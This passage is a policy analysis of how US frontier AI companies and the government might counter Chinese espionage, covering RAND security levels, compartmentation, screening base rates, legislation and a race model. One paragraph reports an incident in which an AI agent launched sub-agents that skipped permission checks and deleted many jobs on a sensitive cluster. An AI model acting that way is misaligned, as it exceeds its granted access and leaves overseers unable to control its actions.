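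The AI sector is exposed because Chinese intelligence officers can approach researchers who speak their language, often have relatives in China and may want to work there one day. Some already have formal ties to China. ITIF cites a 2019 New York Times report that 600 recruits of the Thousand Talents Program, a Chinese scheme to attract scientists, worked for American companies. ITIF calls these "penetrations of the private sector", but the term fits only those who stole secrets.

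The same figures also measure an American advantage, since researchers trained in China help build American models. When they stay in the United States, China loses their work and the money it spent educating them. A company that stopped hiring them would give a foreign intelligence service fewer people to approach, but it would also rule out more than a third of the top researchers at American institutions, and many of them might go to its Chinese rivals.

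Personal ties can also help American intelligence. A researcher in California may have a former classmate at DeepSeek or Alibaba, and the CIA could try to reach the classmate through the researcher. China's travel limits suggest Beijing takes such contacts seriously. The United States has more Chinese-trained researchers to protect than China has American ones, but it may also have more people who know someone inside a Chinese AI company.

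## Security inside AI companies: measures and the evidence for them

Anthropic said in August 2026 that no frontier AI developer, itself included, could reliably protect its model weights from the most capable state hackers. Companies can still make theft slower and easier to notice. Limiting what any one employee can take looks more dependable than trying to identify spies, because screening a large workforce flags far more innocent people than spies.

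### RAND's five levels

Much of the current thinking about AI companies' security goes back to the research organisation RAND. For *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) interviewed 32 people, mostly specialists in security or AI. The report listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords and bribing staff to a military takeover. RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and described a security level to stop each class. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

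| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation (up to) | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, access controls, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million (insiders have less money but more access) | Fewer people with access, software that makes copying hard, an insider-threat programme |
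| 4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, encryption during use |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest services | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 level 4 operations a year. There are only a few frontier AI companies, so each should expect to be a target. Level 2 does not cover insiders, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a company at that level.

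The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about defending against states. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest intelligence services. RAND concluded that nobody could achieve level 5 in 2024.

The framework assumes that the thief is foreign and works in secret. RAND warns that companies have a much harder task where intelligence services use state power in their own countries. DeepSeek could hardly keep its weights from China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), however much it spent on security.

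### Later work on the highest level

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is writing engineering requirements for level 5. Security executives from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed, though they do not necessarily endorse the result. The group wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft, describes a research network with no connection to the outside world. Within it, the model weights sit in smaller sealed zones, each in a single building, that run only tested and signed code. Companies would have to start years ahead, because secure buildings and new chip features take that long to develop.

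RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a narrower design, for sites that only run finished models. The design uses one-way data links, and operators must accept limited connectivity and fixed software. Those limits would suit running a finished model better than research, where the code changes constantly.

A spy might want a company's methods as well as its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to algorithmic secrets. It cites research showing that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a year of progress in methods is worth roughly as much as tripling the number of chips, so the methods are especially valuable to Chinese companies that cannot buy enough chips. Methods are also harder to protect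 than weights, which a company can lock in one place, because they are spread across code, documents, screens and people's heads.

### What companies say about their own protection

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out which attackers the company expects to stop. Anthropic activated stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the policy's aim of making the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" to steal model weights. The policy covered criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

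The policy did not cover state hackers who single out Anthropic. It also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, whom it defined as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. A foreign intelligence service would most want to recruit those people. RAND's level 3 is stricter on this point because the insiders it covers include senior researchers.

Anthropic repeated these exclusions in August 2026, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company expects protection to get harder as it adds data centres and as AI models improve faster than defences. It also expects its countermeasures to make stealing weights more attractive to rivals that can no longer distil its models through fake accounts.

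The same report lists ten controls on Anthropic's weights, including two-party approval, hardware login keys and limits on outgoing bandwidth. Six of the ten have caveats, but the public version hides both the caveats and which controls they apply to. This may well keep useful information from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how complete the protection is.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* expressed doubt in May 2026 that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October, the company had built a prototype of its main research workflows under extreme security, but without equally strong physical protection. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon but still would not promise a specific level of protection against future attackers.

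Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses RAND's security levels to recommend how much security particular AI capabilities need. These recommendations are not evidence that the company has reached those levels. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said that AI companies sometimes still stored model weights on researchers' laptops, which RAND rules out from level 2 upwards.

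### Limiting what anyone can take

Compartmentation works even if nobody knows who the spy is. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a researcher who chooses training data and needs to know how a secret training recipe responds to different data. In a company without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, the team that owns the recipe sends her a summary of the part she needs. At level 3, the summary goes through a logged channel, and software raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged material.

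At level 4, each compartment has its own encryption keys, so a thief who gets into one cannot read the others. At level 5, nobody works in two of the most sensitive compartments at once. Each step slows research. A researcher has to wait for a summary of work in other compartments, and the summary may leave out a detail that would have given her a better idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider the level 5 rule particularly hard for AI companies, because researchers often need to combine findings from several areas.

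Two-person approval stops an employee from acting alone to copy model weights or change how they are protected. A company can enforce it by splitting an encryption key into pieces, so that several holders must act together. A spy then needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. For example, a colleague of the Google engineer Leon Ding scanned Ding's badge for him while Ding was in China. Approval takes the second person's time and keeps the first one waiting, so it suits rare actions such as exporting a model better than everyday experiments. The SL5 draft goes further and requires two authorised people to be present at all times in areas that hold protected information.

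Limits on outgoing data can slow the theft of a model because its weights are large. If a company capped a sealed zone's outgoing connection at one megabit per second, stealing a one-terabyte model through it would take about three months instead of hours. The cap would still allow about 20,000 words of text a second, enough for a few hundred people to use the model at once but not for millions of customers.

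RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The limits would make it especially difficult to train a model across several sites, because the sites must exchange large amounts of data. The SL5 draft would have staff carry any data above the cap on encrypted drives, and it acknowledges that this might make such training infeasible. The cap would do almost nothing to protect algorithmic secrets. At about 3,000 characters a page, the text of the 14,000 pages Ding took could be sent out in under six minutes.

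Encryption usually protects a model's weights in storage but not in use, because a computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by decrypting the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware. The chip receives the key only after proving that it is genuine and running approved software. An administrator who controls the rest of the server should see only encrypted data.

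RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this approach, but it was not ready for production in 2024, and Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. Part of the protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and vendors do not claim that commercial designs can withstand physical attacks on the chip. The draft would also restrict researchers by banning interactive coding in the sealed zones, so even a small change to the code must be tested and signed before they can try it. Experiments that do not need the weights can run elsewhere on the isolated network with fewer checks.

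How much these measures slow research is unknown. Anthropic ran workloads in its prototype to measure the lost productivity, but its public roadmap includes no figure.

### Watching for theft and recruitment

Logs help only if a person or software examines them. Google's logs recorded Ding's uploads long before anyone noticed them. Monitoring software can learn what each account normally does and flag changes, such as an engineer opening hundreds of documents from another team's project. Stronger systems label sensitive files and apply the same labels to copies, so renaming or converting a file does not hide its origin.

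Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027, and to have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or other AI systems. In an incident described in its August report, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an AI agent a task on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. The company found out because the jobs had disappeared. Nobody suspects spying, but because of the gap in logging, a thief who only copied files there might have gone unnoticed.

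Logging barely slows research. Its larger drawbacks are that it takes up analysts' time and that employees may stop exploring unfamiliar projects if looking at them triggers an investigation. Controls that block copying and pasting or screenshots, unlike logging, interrupt ordinary work.

A company can also trace a leak by giving each team a slightly different version of a sensitive document. The company has to choose the changes carefully, because a false setting in a training recipe could ruin an experiment.

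Under reporting rules, staff must tell the company about foreign contacts, outside jobs or travel. The SL5 draft divides access into five tiers and introduces reporting of foreign contacts and second jobs in the third tier and of travel in the fourth. The rules give honest employees an ordinary reason to mention a strange consulting offer. A spy can lie, but investigators can check what the spy reported if a hidden relationship comes to light.

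The rules are a small burden when staff only have to fill in a form. The burden grows once travel needs approval, because researchers may miss conferences where they would have learned something or met future colleagues. RAND's level 5 for algorithmic secrets could require some staff to live on site. Many of the best researchers would probably refuse, and a rival might hire them.

Briefings on how recruiters work and whom to call about a suspicious approach are among the cheapest measures. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted considered human intelligence the most important threat, and worried particularly about employees who reveal secrets by accident in conversations and conference talks. Briefing each employee for an hour or two a year might prevent some of these accidents, but it will not stop people who volunteer to spy.

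It also would not stop someone from bugging a meeting. The recorder OpenAI says it found was plugged into the back of a television (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI fires Saudi employee accused of planting a bug*). Physical searches and locked meeting rooms address that risk without hindering research much, though they require staff.

Contractors need the same limits on access as employees, but companies often know less about them. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained a digital access key and were using models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one of those models was Mythos Preview, among the company's most capable. The contractors had access to it for about two weeks. Anthropic blocked them within 90 minutes of learning about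 the access and said nobody had taken any model weights.

Only the vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people who did this work on the same platforms. Checking each of them thoroughly would be slow and expensive. Giving each contractor a key that works for one model and expires after a few days would probably protect more and cost less, although it would add some administration.

Departing staff are another risk. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme, which collects cases of insider crime, found that many people who stole intellectual property did so within about a month of leaving. When someone resigns, a company can review their recent downloads, end their access promptly and remind them of their confidentiality duties. These steps take hours per departure and barely affect other people's research. They would miss people who copied files long before resigning, as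 Ding did, and people who remember what they need.

### Why screening flags mostly innocent people

When the base rate of spies is low, even a test that catches them all flags mostly innocent people. A realistic test also misses some spies. Suppose that 5 of a company's 5,000 employees are foreign agents, and a test catches 90 percent of agents while wrongly flagging 5 percent of everyone else. (These numbers are invented.) On average:

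- the test flags 4.5 of the 5 agents;
- it also flags about 250 of the 4,995 innocent employees;
- about 254 people are therefore under suspicion, and 4.5 divided by 254 is 1.8 percent.

Although the test sounds accurate, fewer than 2 in 100 of the employees it flags are agents. For half of them to be agents, the test would have to wrongly flag only about 1 in 1,100 innocent employees.

A second test that was just as accurate and made unrelated mistakes would narrow the suspects to about 16 or 17, of whom 4 would be agents. But real tests often make the same mistakes. Software that tracks foreign contacts and an interviewer who asks about them could both flag an engineer who phones his parents in Shanghai every week.

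In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, did a similar calculation in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* for a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, including 10 spies. If the lie detector were set to catch 8 of the spies, 1,598 innocent people would also fail, so only about 1 in 200 of those who failed would be a spy. Changing the threshold so that only 41 people failed would let 8 of the 10 spies pass.

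In both examples, 1 in 1,000 people is a spy. The council's test does worse because it wrongly flags about 16 percent of innocent people, compared with 5 percent in the other example. The council concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees, although the prospect of a test might deter some spies or prompt confessions. A private company would have even less reason to trust polygraphs, because nobody has measured their accuracy on its staff.

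A flag can still be useful if its consequences are mild. Asking the 254 flagged people to explain an unusual download might take a few minutes per person, but suspending them would stop a lot of research and punish about 250 innocent employees.

### Screening by nationality or by conduct

In the same example, screening by nationality would give a much worse result than the test of conduct, even assuming a strong link between nationality and spying. Suppose that 1,500 of the 5,000 employees are Chinese citizens, and that 4 of the 5 agents are among them. Treating all 1,500 as suspects would find 1 agent for every 375 people and miss the fifth agent.

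A foreign intelligence service can also learn a nationality rule by watching whom the company hires, then get around it by recruiting someone of a nationality the rule allows. Suspicion based on nationality is hard to end because employees cannot explain away their birthplace as they might an unexpected download.

Narrowing the search by access is more useful. If 200 employees can reach the most valuable secrets, a foreign service has good reason to concentrate on them. Suppose 2 of the 5 agents are in that group. The original test would then flag about 12 of the 200, and about 15 percent of those flagged would be agents. Most would still be innocent, but a security team could investigate each case properly. Compartmentation would limit what the three agents outside the group could steal.

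Feith recommended a similar approach to Congress, saying that insider security should look at privileged access, conduct, undisclosed affiliations and unusual activity, while protecting civil liberties. Unlike Chinese citizenship, an undisclosed job at a Chinese start-up is a fact about what someone did.

The best argument for considering employees' nationality is the risk of coercion, not disloyalty. China's Ministry of State Security can threaten relatives in China more easily than relatives in the United States. But a company can respond to that risk by telling all staff whom they can contact in confidence if officials approach their families. Employees who expect to lose their jobs over such an approach have a strong reason to hide it, which would make them easier to blackmail.

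RAND's level 5 includes a form of nationality rule for specific algorithmic secrets: it restricts access to people cleared by a single government and rules out routine sharing with foreign staff. That may be justified for a small project whose loss would be a national emergency. Applying the rule to a whole company would exclude a large share of the top researchers, and it still would not exclude every spy. Jerry Chun Shing Lee, who conspired to give China defence secrets, had been a CIA officer.

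A disciplined agent may do nothing that monitoring would flag, so a lack of alerts does not prove that a company has no spies.

### What the research has tested

Much insider-threat research examines people who were caught, and spies who were not caught may have behaved differently. According to the federal security guidance reproduced in the SL5 draft, there is "compelling evidence" that some insider crimes often follow signs such as persistent disgruntlement and conflicts with colleagues. This can help a manager decide when to pay attention, but it does not show how many equally unhappy employees never stole anything, which a company needs to know before it treats unhappiness as a warning sign.

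RAND's levels are based largely on expert judgement. For the report on algorithmic secrets, 20 specialists marked each method of theft as feasible or not for each class of attacker, and the researchers combined the answers into scores from 1 to 5. People with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered measures such as soundproofed and shielded rooms essential for defending against states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted that these measures were necessary or worth the money. Intelligence officers know about operations that never become public, which may explain part of the disagreement.

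The specialists rated several methods as feasible even for amateurs, including exploiting exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These methods work mainly because the defender has made mistakes. A company that has not fixed those mistakes has little reason to start with measures such as soundproofed rooms.

No published trial has tested whether any of these measures reduces spying at a frontier AI company. Such a trial would be difficult because spies are rare and the successful ones stay hidden. A company could spend years comparing ten teams that use two-person approval with ten that don't, and never learn of a theft in either group.

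Smaller questions are easier to test. A company could introduce two-person approval in randomly chosen teams first and measure how long their experiments take. It could hire outsiders to pose as recruiters, with legal safeguards, and count how many employees report the approach before and after a briefing. It could also ask a trusted employee to try to remove a harmless file the size of a model. RAND recommends repeated attempts to remove weights as a test at level 4. Publishing even rough results would help other companies decide which restrictions are worth the lost research time.

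## Government options and their costs

AI companies can secure their model weights, but only the government can intercept a foreign intelligence service's messages, refuse visas or change espionage law. A series of congressional hearings in 2026 examined how to use these powers. Nearly every witness accepted that Chinese theft is a serious problem, but they disagreed over whether to focus on a few valuable secrets and suspicious conduct or to restrict Chinese involvement in American science and business much more widely.

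### The 2026 hearings

Former officials told Congress that American agencies had long focused on other priorities. *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee* (Lyons, April 2026) describes a CIA career focused on adversaries' capabilities and intentions, not on intellectual property theft. H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in President Trump's first term, told the House intelligence committee on 21 July that counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking China's efforts to place people in American firms. According to DiMolfetta, the White House has ordered the FBI and the intelligence agencies to protect quantum computing research from foreign spies. It has also told agencies to help safeguard advanced AI, but without a dedicated counterintelligence plan like the one for quantum research.

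The sharpest disagreement over remedies came on 25 June, before the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In *Statement for the Record*, Shedd (2026), a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, called for "nuclear-level safeguards" for model weights and chip designs. He also wants Congress to redefine economic espionage, revive the Justice Department's China Initiative, make researchers disclose foreign affiliations and ban partnerships with institutions linked to the Chinese military.

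His statement does not define "nuclear-level", but the phrase has a legal precedent. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thought of it without government help. A similar law for AI would let officials control a company's own training methods, which they cannot classify now. It would also immediately force a frontier AI company to keep many of its best researchers away from the models they had built, because the government normally gives security clearances only to citizens.

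John Yang, who heads the civil-rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, argued against broad measures in *Testimony of John C. Yang* (2026). He recalls that in 2020 a senior Justice Department official directed all 94 US attorneys' districts to bring cases of Chinese espionage or economic theft, with no apparent reason to think that each district had any. Prosecutors under such a directive will be tempted to bring weak cases.

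Yang's best example predates the China Initiative. Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the National Weather Service, sent publicly available information to a former classmate in China. When investigators asked when she had last seen him, she said she thought it was 2011. They had actually met in 2012, and prosecutors charged her with making a false statement. They later dropped all charges, but her department still tried to fire her. Her case shows how an investigator who starts from suspicion can treat an ordinary memory lapse as evidence of guilt.

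Some of Yang's other evidence is weaker. He links the China Initiative to a two-year fall in new international students, although tuition costs and other visa policies could also have deterred them. But his recommendations are hard to fault on security grounds. He told the committee, "We should use a scalpel, not a sledgehammer" (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). He wants policies to rest on specific evidence of conduct, not on ancestry, and wants agencies to stop treating paperwork errors as crimes.

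The two sides agreed more on principles than on proposals. The transcript of *China's Economic Espionage and Subnational Influence in the United States* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) shows that the Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, agreed with his Democratic counterpart, Ro Khanna, that China's government must be distinguished from Chinese Americans. Khanna also said that "we don't steal China's technology", but the NSA stole Huawei's source code.

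### Reviving the China Initiative

The *Protect America's Innovation and Economic Security from CCP Act* (2025), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would carry out one of Shedd's proposals by creating a "CCP Initiative" in the Justice Department's National Security Division for six years. The division would have to give the programme its own resources and could use them for work on other countries only in exceptional circumstances. It would also have to report each year on the programme's progress, costs and effect on Chinese espionage.

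The new programme could repeat the faults of the old one. Its supporters can point out that the bill gives priority to prosecuting trade-secret theft, hacking and economic espionage, and does not mention grant forms. However, the bill also calls for a strategy on "nontraditional collectors", including researchers in universities, and ends its list of aims with "any other threats" from China. That wording is broad enough to allow the same kinds of cases again. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring the department to report how many cases it dropped or lost, which the bill does not do.

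The division's counterintelligence section has already lost many of its prosecutors. Reserving some of those who remain for China would leave fewer for Russia and Iran unless the department hired more.

Earlier attempts show that the idea has limited support. The House passed a previous version 237 to 180 in September 2024 (McKenzie 2024), but it did not become law. Advancing Justice – AAJC's *House drops effort to revive China Initiative* reports that lawmakers later removed similar instructions from a 2026 spending bill, after 82 groups supported a letter opposing them.

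### Feith's plan: finding the companies that matter

David Feith's proposals address a different problem, that the government may not know which companies to protect. A start-up can go from obscure to strategically important in six months, for example when a prototype suddenly works. Feith calls this crossing a "counterintelligence threshold". He says Washington tends to notice such a company only after it wins a defence contract or suffers a break-in, while Chinese recruiters and investors are looking for it the whole time.

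He wants the intelligence agencies to lead a permanent "technology CI mission" with the FBI and several departments, including Commerce and Energy. Its staff would identify companies as they cross the threshold and study how China tries to target them. A founder who received an odd approach from an investor would have a named counterintelligence officer to call. The government would also offer security assessments, threat intelligence and advice on foreign partnerships. Companies would take part voluntarily at first and face stricter duties only if they took on classified information or sensitive contracts.

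He proposes a "security compact" for frontier AI companies, which crossed any sensible threshold long ago. The government would provide classified intelligence and help with investigations and staff vetting. In return, the companies would meet serious standards for monitoring, privileged access and contractors.

A government list of newly important companies would be extremely useful to the MSS. The agencies would have to protect it at least as well as the secrets of the companies on it, and suspected Chinese hackers have reportedly broken into CIA and FBI networks. A start-up might also avoid the scheme for fear of scaring off foreign investors and staff. Feith could answer that China is already compiling its own list and that a company can decline the help. His plan also requires officers to take companies' calls, and many FBI counterintelligence squads are badly understaffed.

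### Sharing intelligence and vetting staff

Intelligence agencies sometimes know things that no company could discover, such as which project a foreign service has told its officers to learn about. The CIA has reportedly begun briefing leading AI companies on Chinese targets. Routine briefings would require staff with security clearances and secure rooms at each company, so that a warning could reach somebody able to act on it.

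A June 2026 White House executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a classified process for assessing how well AI models can hack, and lets officials share the results with developers. Austin and Barsky (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, explain that the order also creates a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, and that the government's review of advanced models is voluntary. Under the review, the government can ask for access to a powerful new model for up to 30 days before release, subject to conditions on insider risk and confidentiality, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The order is mainly about what AI models could do to computer networks. It could help a company find weaknesses in its defences, but it does little about an employee who is working for a foreign service.

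Threat sharing is hardest when the intelligence is about a person. If the FBI tells a company that one of its engineers may be in contact with the MSS, the company cannot see the evidence and the engineer cannot respond to it. A cautious employer will probably move her off important work or find a reason to dismiss her, even if the contact was a misunderstanding. Warnings about methods, false company names and suspicious accounts avoid most of this problem, so agencies should normally issue those instead. When agencies do name someone, an independent reviewer cleared to see the evidence could check it before the employer acts.

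Government vetting of staff would go further. Companies now rely on ordinary background checks, which reveal criminal records and false degrees but seldom a secret relationship. According to ITIF, Xiaorong You took trade secrets from Coca-Cola and then joined Eastman Chemical partly to steal more. A jury convicted her of economic espionage in 2021. A government check would have helped Eastman only if investigators already had reason to suspect her.

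Screening at private nuclear power stations offers a workable model. Federal rules require a background investigation, an FBI fingerprint check and a psychological assessment before anyone can enter the most sensitive areas unescorted. Workers do not need a security clearance, and those who fail the screening can ask for a review. An AI version could cover the few hundred people at each company who have access to model weights or the most valuable training methods.

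Because spies are rare, such vetting would still flag far more innocent people than spies. Investigators would also struggle to check an applicant's past in China, and a well-prepared agent would pass. The best reply is that limiting the check to a small group makes careful investigation affordable, and that the prospect of vetting may deter some people from applying. A company would be mistaken to relax its internal controls because the government had approved its staff.

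### Security standards by law

The case for compulsory security standards is that AI companies have reason to spend less on security than the country would want. A company whose model is stolen loses some revenue, but the military and the public bear much of the harm. A company that slows its researchers with strict controls may also fall behind one that doesn't. A rule for all American developers would remove that disadvantage among them, though not against Chinese ones.

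The defence authorisation act for 2026 told the Pentagon to develop a framework of physical and cyber security standards for AI. Mahmood points out that the framework has no deadline for taking effect and applies only to direct military contractors. He wants Congress to make the Pentagon impose standards on every AI developer. He also proposes that NSA specialists test the companies by simulating break-ins and attempts to corrupt a model during training.

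Mahmood's most original suggestion, which would cost very little, is for Congress to forbid AI companies from punishing employees who report security weaknesses through approved channels. He cites reports that companies discouraged security staff from telling policymakers about serious flaws. Engineers work at these companies every day, so they can notice lapses that occasional inspections might miss.

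Covering "all" developers would be excessive because it would include university laboratories and start-ups whose models are not worth stealing. A threshold based on a model's abilities or training cost would exclude them. A more serious objection is that nobody has shown which security measures reduce spying at AI companies, so a detailed rulebook might lock companies into expensive measures that don't work. Regulators could instead set a test, such as a staged theft of a harmless file, and let each company decide how to pass. Passing would still require measures that slow research.

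### Filling the FBI's empty posts

Every option that involves investigating people depends on the FBI. The former officials who testified in July wanted more resources for protecting AI companies, and the bureau has asked Congress to fund 154 more counterintelligence positions.

Congress can fund the posts, but the heads of the FBI's field offices decide which ones to fill. Congress could require the FBI to spend the money only on those posts, or to report privately how many each office has filled. The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on changing the FBI's annual report of case data, and these figures would fit naturally in that report.

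The administration has a serious argument for putting crime first, since a gang may kill somebody this month, while a stolen training method may never cause visible harm. But filling the 154 posts would hardly weaken the bureau's work on crime, because they amount to about 0.4 percent of the positions in its budget request. Experience would take longer to restore, because a new agent needs years to learn how a foreign service works and to earn the trust of sources. A decision to rebuild in 2027 would therefore not bring back the squads of 2024 for some time.

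This option is probably the best supported, since it requires no new law and no new theory of what motivates Chinese engineers. It would also make the other proposals less dangerous to innocent people, because an experienced squad is more likely to clear them quickly.

### Who may come, and who may stay

Some politicians want to reduce the risk by restricting who can enter the United States. Since 2020, a presidential proclamation has barred many Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to military research institutions. In March 2025, Representative Riley Moore proposed the Stop CCP VISAS Act, which would end student visas for all Chinese citizens.

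Supporters of a ban argue that Chinese law can oblige these students to help the intelligence services and that Beijing can put pressure on their families. Mahmood makes a similar argument about "unvetted foreign nationals" at AI companies, although none of his five recommendations would limit whom those companies hire. The risk of coercion is real, but a ban on students would not have applied to Dongfan Chung, a naturalised citizen, and it would deprive American AI companies of many future researchers.

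US law generally bans hiring discrimination by national origin, but it exempts jobs that require a security clearance under a statute or executive order. If Congress required clearances for access to model weights, companies could lawfully deny most foreign citizens that access. This might be tolerable for a few dozen jobs guarding a model with dangerous abilities. Extending the requirement to whole research departments would hurt the United States more through lost talent than most spies could by stealing secrets.

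The United States could also grant permanent residence faster. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a government advisory body, recommended green cards for everyone who earns a doctorate in science or engineering at an accredited American university. Current law normally limits each country's citizens to 7 percent of the green cards for workers each year, so Chinese applicants often wait for years.

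The wait for permanent residence creates a security weakness. A researcher whose right to stay depends on her employer has good reason to keep quiet if an official in China contacts her parents. With permanent residence, she could report the contact without fearing that losing her job would lead to deportation. She would also be more likely to build her career in the United States.

However, granting residence creates a security risk, because it lifts the export-licence rules on what an employer can share with a foreign engineer. A patient intelligence service could exploit a faster route to residence, as it can exploit the present one. The government could reduce this risk by vetting applicants properly when they apply, since it already has a reason then to ask about past employers and affiliations.

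### Changing the law on espionage

Leon Ding's acquittal on the economic espionage counts has made the definition of that crime an obvious candidate for reform. The Senate intelligence bill has sections on espionage offences, the protection of trade secrets and the meaning of a "foreign instrumentality" in the economic espionage law. The present test requires substantial state ownership, control or sponsorship. A looser one could cover private Chinese companies that answer to the Communist Party but do not belong to the state.

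That would close a gap, because a private company in China can find it very hard to refuse an official request. But if the test were loose enough to cover any Chinese company, economic espionage would include any trade-secret theft involving a Chinese employer. An engineer who took files to a car start-up in Guangzhou could face the same charge as someone working for the MSS. Juries would learn nothing from the label, and the already unreliable case counts would be even harder to interpret.

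A new definition also probably would not have saved the verdict against Ding, which was overturned mainly because of timing. Congress could remove the requirement to prove what a thief intended or knew about the beneficiary, but that requirement is the main difference between economic espionage and trade secret theft.

Shedd wants penalties to match the harm to national security. Higher maximum sentences would probably change little, because Ding's sentence was already far below the existing maximum. A law aimed at sentencing would have to change how judges value stolen secrets, and that value is hard to measure when the thief never sold or used them.

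### Where the measures stand

The executive order is the only recent measure that agencies can already use across the whole industry. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) came out in August, a few weeks after the House intelligence committee approved its own version with counterintelligence reforms, according to ExecutiveGov. Johnson reports that the October bill on distillation would also bring companies together to discuss cyber defence.

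| Measure | Main relevance | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| Defence authorisation act for 2026 | Security framework for military AI contractors | Law, with no deadline for putting the framework into effect |
| Executive order on advanced AI | Voluntary model review, cybersecurity clearinghouse | Signed 2 June 2026 |
| CCP Initiative bill (H.R. 1468) | Revives the China Initiative under a new name | Sent to the full House, 15 June 2026 |
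| Senate intelligence bill for 2027 (S. 4615) | Sections on espionage law, AI intelligence sharing and a counterintelligence office at Commerce | On the Senate calendar, 20 May 2026; committee report, 5 August |
| House intelligence bill for 2027 | Counterintelligence reforms | Approved in committee, July 2026 |
| Distillation bill | Federal guidance for companies | Proposed 22 October 2026 |

Bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. The House select committee must publish its findings and legislative proposals by 31 December 2026, according to Legis1.

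The Cipher Brief's *An All-of-Society Approach to US Counterintelligence* argues that the best protection against discrimination is for the government to publish its strategy and let the public debate it. The government has to keep operations secret, but it can publish its rules for opening a case on an engineer. Honest employees would then also know what they need to report.

### Does better secrecy make AI safer?

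So far, researchers, companies and agencies have borne the costs. Good counterintelligence could also make AI development more dangerous by changing how the two countries race.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the best-known model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a team's position in the race is its capability minus its safety, and the team in front builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI is safe, so a level of 0.7 leaves a 30 percent chance of a disaster that ruins everyone. The model also includes "enmity", which measures how much a team minds losing. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

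In a race between two teams with an enmity of 1, chance sets each team's capability anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both settle on a safety level of 0.5, which leaves a 50 percent risk of disaster. Cutting safety to 0.49 would raise a team's chance of winning from 50 to about 51 percent, but lower its chance of winning safely from 25 percent to just under 25. Raising safety to 0.51 would not help either.

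Suppose both teams can see each other's capability scores, 0.8 for the leader and 0.6 for the other team. If the leader spends 0.3 on safety, its position falls to 0.5. The other team can then spend 0.05 and take the lead at 0.55, with a small chance of a safe victory instead of none. To prevent this, the leader can spend only its 0.2 advantage on safety, which raises the risk of disaster to 80 percent.

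A visible lead can lower the risk if it is large enough. If the leader were ahead by 0.7, it could choose a safety level of 0.7, and the risk would be 30 percent. But when chance sets both capabilities, the gap is smaller than 0.5 three times out of four. The average gap is one third, so the average risk is about 67 percent when the teams can see each other, compared with 50 percent when they are blind. On these assumptions, a spy who reports only how far each side has got raises the average risk.

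Hostility matters at least as much. If enmity is 0.5 in the same example, the trailing team would rather let a careful rival win than take the lead with almost no safety. The leader, with a gap of 0.2, could then double its safety level to 0.4. Two blind teams would choose full safety.

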